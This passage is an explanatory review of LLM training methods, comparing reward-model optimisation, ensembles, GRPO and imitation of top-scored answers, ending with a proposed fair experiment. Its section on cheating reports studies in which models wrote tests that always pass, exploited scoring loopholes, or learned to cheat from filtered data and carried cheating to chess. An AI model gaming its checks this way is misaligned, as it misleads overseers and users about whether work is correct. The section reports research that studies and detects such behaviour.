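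In the experiment, even a small ε made many more of the chosen solutions wrong before the weak score fell noticeably. Searching fewer solutions would have reduced this effect. The researcher thought real reward models were rarely adversarial in this way, and noted that choosing among finished solutions doesn't capture what happens when a policy learns from a reward model over time.

### Several reward models instead of one

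If several reward models score an answer and only one rates it highly, that rating is probably a mistake. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and compared three ways of combining the scores. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers also ran a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

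Suppose the five models all score one answer 2, and score another 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The averages are 2 and 2.4, so taking the average favours the second answer. Taking the lowest score favours the first, whose lowest score is 2 rather than 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 2 and −1.5, which also favours the first.

All three rules improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model in best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 draws and no wrong labels. With a quarter of the labels wrong, they improved it by as much as 75 per cent. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

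In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small Kullback–Leibler penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably worsening the result. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final result was clearly worse.

Ensembles make reward models safer to optimise, but they only reveal mistakes on which the members disagree. All five models here started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, so if raters prefer long answers, all five will learn to score them higher.

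Another approach is to make a single reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against the answers that a search would select, much as conservative objective models do for designs. On a summarisation task, choosing the highest-rated answer worked significantly better with this reward model than with an ordinary one, even though the resulting policy was far from the starting policy.

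### Recorded answers and fresh ones

In RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training, whereas filtered imitation and DPO normally use a fixed set. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They trained offline policies on recorded pairs of answers and used the same objective to train online policies on pairs those policies had just generated. A preference model trained on the same recorded pairs chose the better answer in each new pair, so the online policies had no extra human information.

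A larger gold model judged the results on four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online and offline policies both improved and then got worse as they moved away from the starting model, but the online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline policies but only one fixed set for the online ones.

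Neither the narrower range of the recorded answers nor their lower quality convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies didn't close it. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two answers was preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Using recorded answers similar to those the starting policy would write did help offline training.

This is evidence for using a learned model, which can score answers that no person has seen. A fixed dataset covers mistakes that other writers made. Once training has changed the policy, it makes its own mistakes, and correcting those requires new scores. However, the offline methods here learned from both preferred and rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't test imitating only the best answers.

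### When a program marks the answers

By 2025, much of the research had moved to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. Because the check provides the label, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning needs a reward model on these tasks. Comparisons between them therefore leave out the gap between a learned reward model and the true objective, but they show whether copying successful answers is enough.

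The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws several answers to each problem and adjusts the policy according to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. If one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

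*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with repeated rejection sampling. Each round of rejection sampling has the current policy answer a batch of problems, discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The experiments used about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four answers to each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The improved version of rejection sampling corrects for small changes in the policy since it generated the answers, and limits the size of each correction.

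| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Improved rejection sampling | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training only on correct answers worked almost as well as GRPO and led to faster learning at first. GRPO overtook it later, when the model trained on correct answers no longer varied its answers enough to discover much that was new. Xiong and colleagues found that most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler form of reinforcement learning came from ignoring problems where every answer was wrong, because training on those problems was harmful.

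A newer experiment found a much larger gap. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on small sets of puzzles. Each puzzle gives a range of whole numbers and a list of steps, such as keeping only the multiples of 7 and adding them up. Imitation used the correct answers from a single batch of 192 per puzzle, written by the original model. GRPO drew new answers from the current policy throughout its 300 steps. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training, ran each method three times, and tuned imitation with 27 trial runs but used a single recipe for GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 300 new puzzles that each policy solved, compared with 67.3% for the original model.

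| Training puzzles | Imitating correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| The 73 of those that the model solved sometimes but not always | 66.9 | 77.8 |

Imitation barely improved on the original model, while GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than imitation. Some answers reached the length limit and scored zero, but GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points if every such answer counted in imitation's favour. Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard puzzles, of which the original model solved 29 per cent, the imitation-trained models 23 to 30 per cent and the GRPO-trained models 41 to 58 per cent.

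Part of the reason is that most of the correct answers are for easy puzzles. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers used for imitation were for hard puzzles. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per puzzle might have narrowed the gap, but didn't test this.

Running imitation on the 73 training puzzles in three rounds, with fresh answers from the latest policy each time, also raised its score on the 300 new puzzles from 66.9 to 70.1, about 30 per cent of the way to GRPO's score. This gain is only slightly larger than the 2.3 points by which scores could vary between computers. Xiong and colleagues collected new answers throughout training and had thousands of times as many problems, which may be why imitation did so well in their experiment. On this evidence, copying the best answers works when they keep coming from the current policy, and works much worse when they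 all come from one old batch.

GRPO made the model more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but didn't widen the range of puzzles it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the original model solved 98 per cent at least once, and the GRPO policies solved about 96 per cent. The main argument for searching a learned model is that it can find something better than anything in the data, but that contributed little here.

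### Whether top-scored answers teach cheating

A program that scores answers can also give full marks to a wrong one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding tasks in which the model could write the test function that checked its own work. An empty test earned as much as a correct solution. After reinforcement learning, 49.8 per cent of the model's answers to prompts like those used in training combined a wrong solution with a test that always passes. A loophole doesn't always lead to cheating, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its first attempts to produce cheating by reinforcement learning failed. Those attempts mainly used Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

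Training on top-rated answers does not prevent reward hacking if the answers that cheat score highest. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) applies rejection-sampling fine-tuning to mathematics and coding prompts that contain a loophole. A filter based only on final scores keeps the answers that used the loophole. The paper proposes a filter based on how each answer would change the network during training, which discards answers that appear to cheat. Of the answers it kept, 88 per cent passed counterfactual tests designed to expose cheating, compared with 71 per cent for an earlier filter.

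Removing answers that cheat may still not be enough to stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout asked a model for solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, removed the answers that cheated, and fine-tuned the model on the honest ones without that prompt. It then cheated more often than before. The outcomes in the training data were honest, but the reasoning still showed the prompt's influence. In an analysis added to the work, half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. So even a perfectly accurate mark for the outcome doesn't describe everything that a policy learns by copying the whole answer.

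This happened because the researchers deliberately asked for cheating. A company might do something similar by accident if it collected its top-scored answers from a model that already tended to cheat. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports a related effect. Letting gpt-4o-mini reflect on its failures and try again, then fine-tuning it on the highly rewarded results, may have made it more likely to learn to cheat than ordinary expert iteration did.

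Cheating learned by imitation can also spread to other tasks. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models fine-tuned on examples of minor, harmless cheating. One of them tried to cheat in 94 per cent of chess games. Fine-tuning on top-scored answers and reinforcement learning can therefore both teach cheating. One practical advantage of imitation is that a company can inspect a fixed set of answers before training on it. Reinforcement learning produces its examples during training, and once a policy finds a cheat that earns a high reward, further training makes that cheat more common.

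### A fair test

Optimising a reward model worked better than imitation when the human data consisted of choices between two mediocre answers and the researchers stopped optimising early enough. It lost its advantage when they optimised further or had too few comparisons to train on. When answers could be marked exactly, imitation did nearly as well as reinforcement learning if the model kept generating new answers to imitate, and much worse if it didn't. None of these experiments compared OpenAI's FeedME method, which imitated only answers that people gave the top rating, with optimising a reward model fitted to the same ratings.

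Such a test would start from one language model, one set of requests and one fixed budget of human marks, with many marked answers to each request. It would compare five policies:

1. One that imitates all the marked answers.
2. One that imitates the answer to each request with the highest human mark.
3. One that imitates the answer to each request that a reward model, fitted to the marks, rates highest among the same recorded answers.
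4. One that imitates the reward model's favourites among freshly drawn answers.
5. One trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model.

Each step in the list changes one thing. Comparing the second policy with the third shows whether the reward model helps by averaging out noise in the marks. Comparing the third with the fourth shows whether searching beyond the record helps or harms, and the last step adds continued optimisation. If any policy gets new human marks during training, the others should get the same number.

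The researchers would have to use only the ratings they had paid for to decide when to stop each method, because a company would have no other evidence. The judges should be people who gave none of those ratings and have time to check facts and run code. They should compare answers of similar length, and some of the tasks should have their loopholes closed beforehand.

The test also needs to be large. With 805 instructions, as in *AlpacaFarm*, the difference between two methods' win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their results are independent, so PPO's lead of 4.4 points over best-of-1,024 sampling could be chance. About 3,200 instructions would halve the standard error, and asking the judges to compare the two methods' answers directly would reduce it further.
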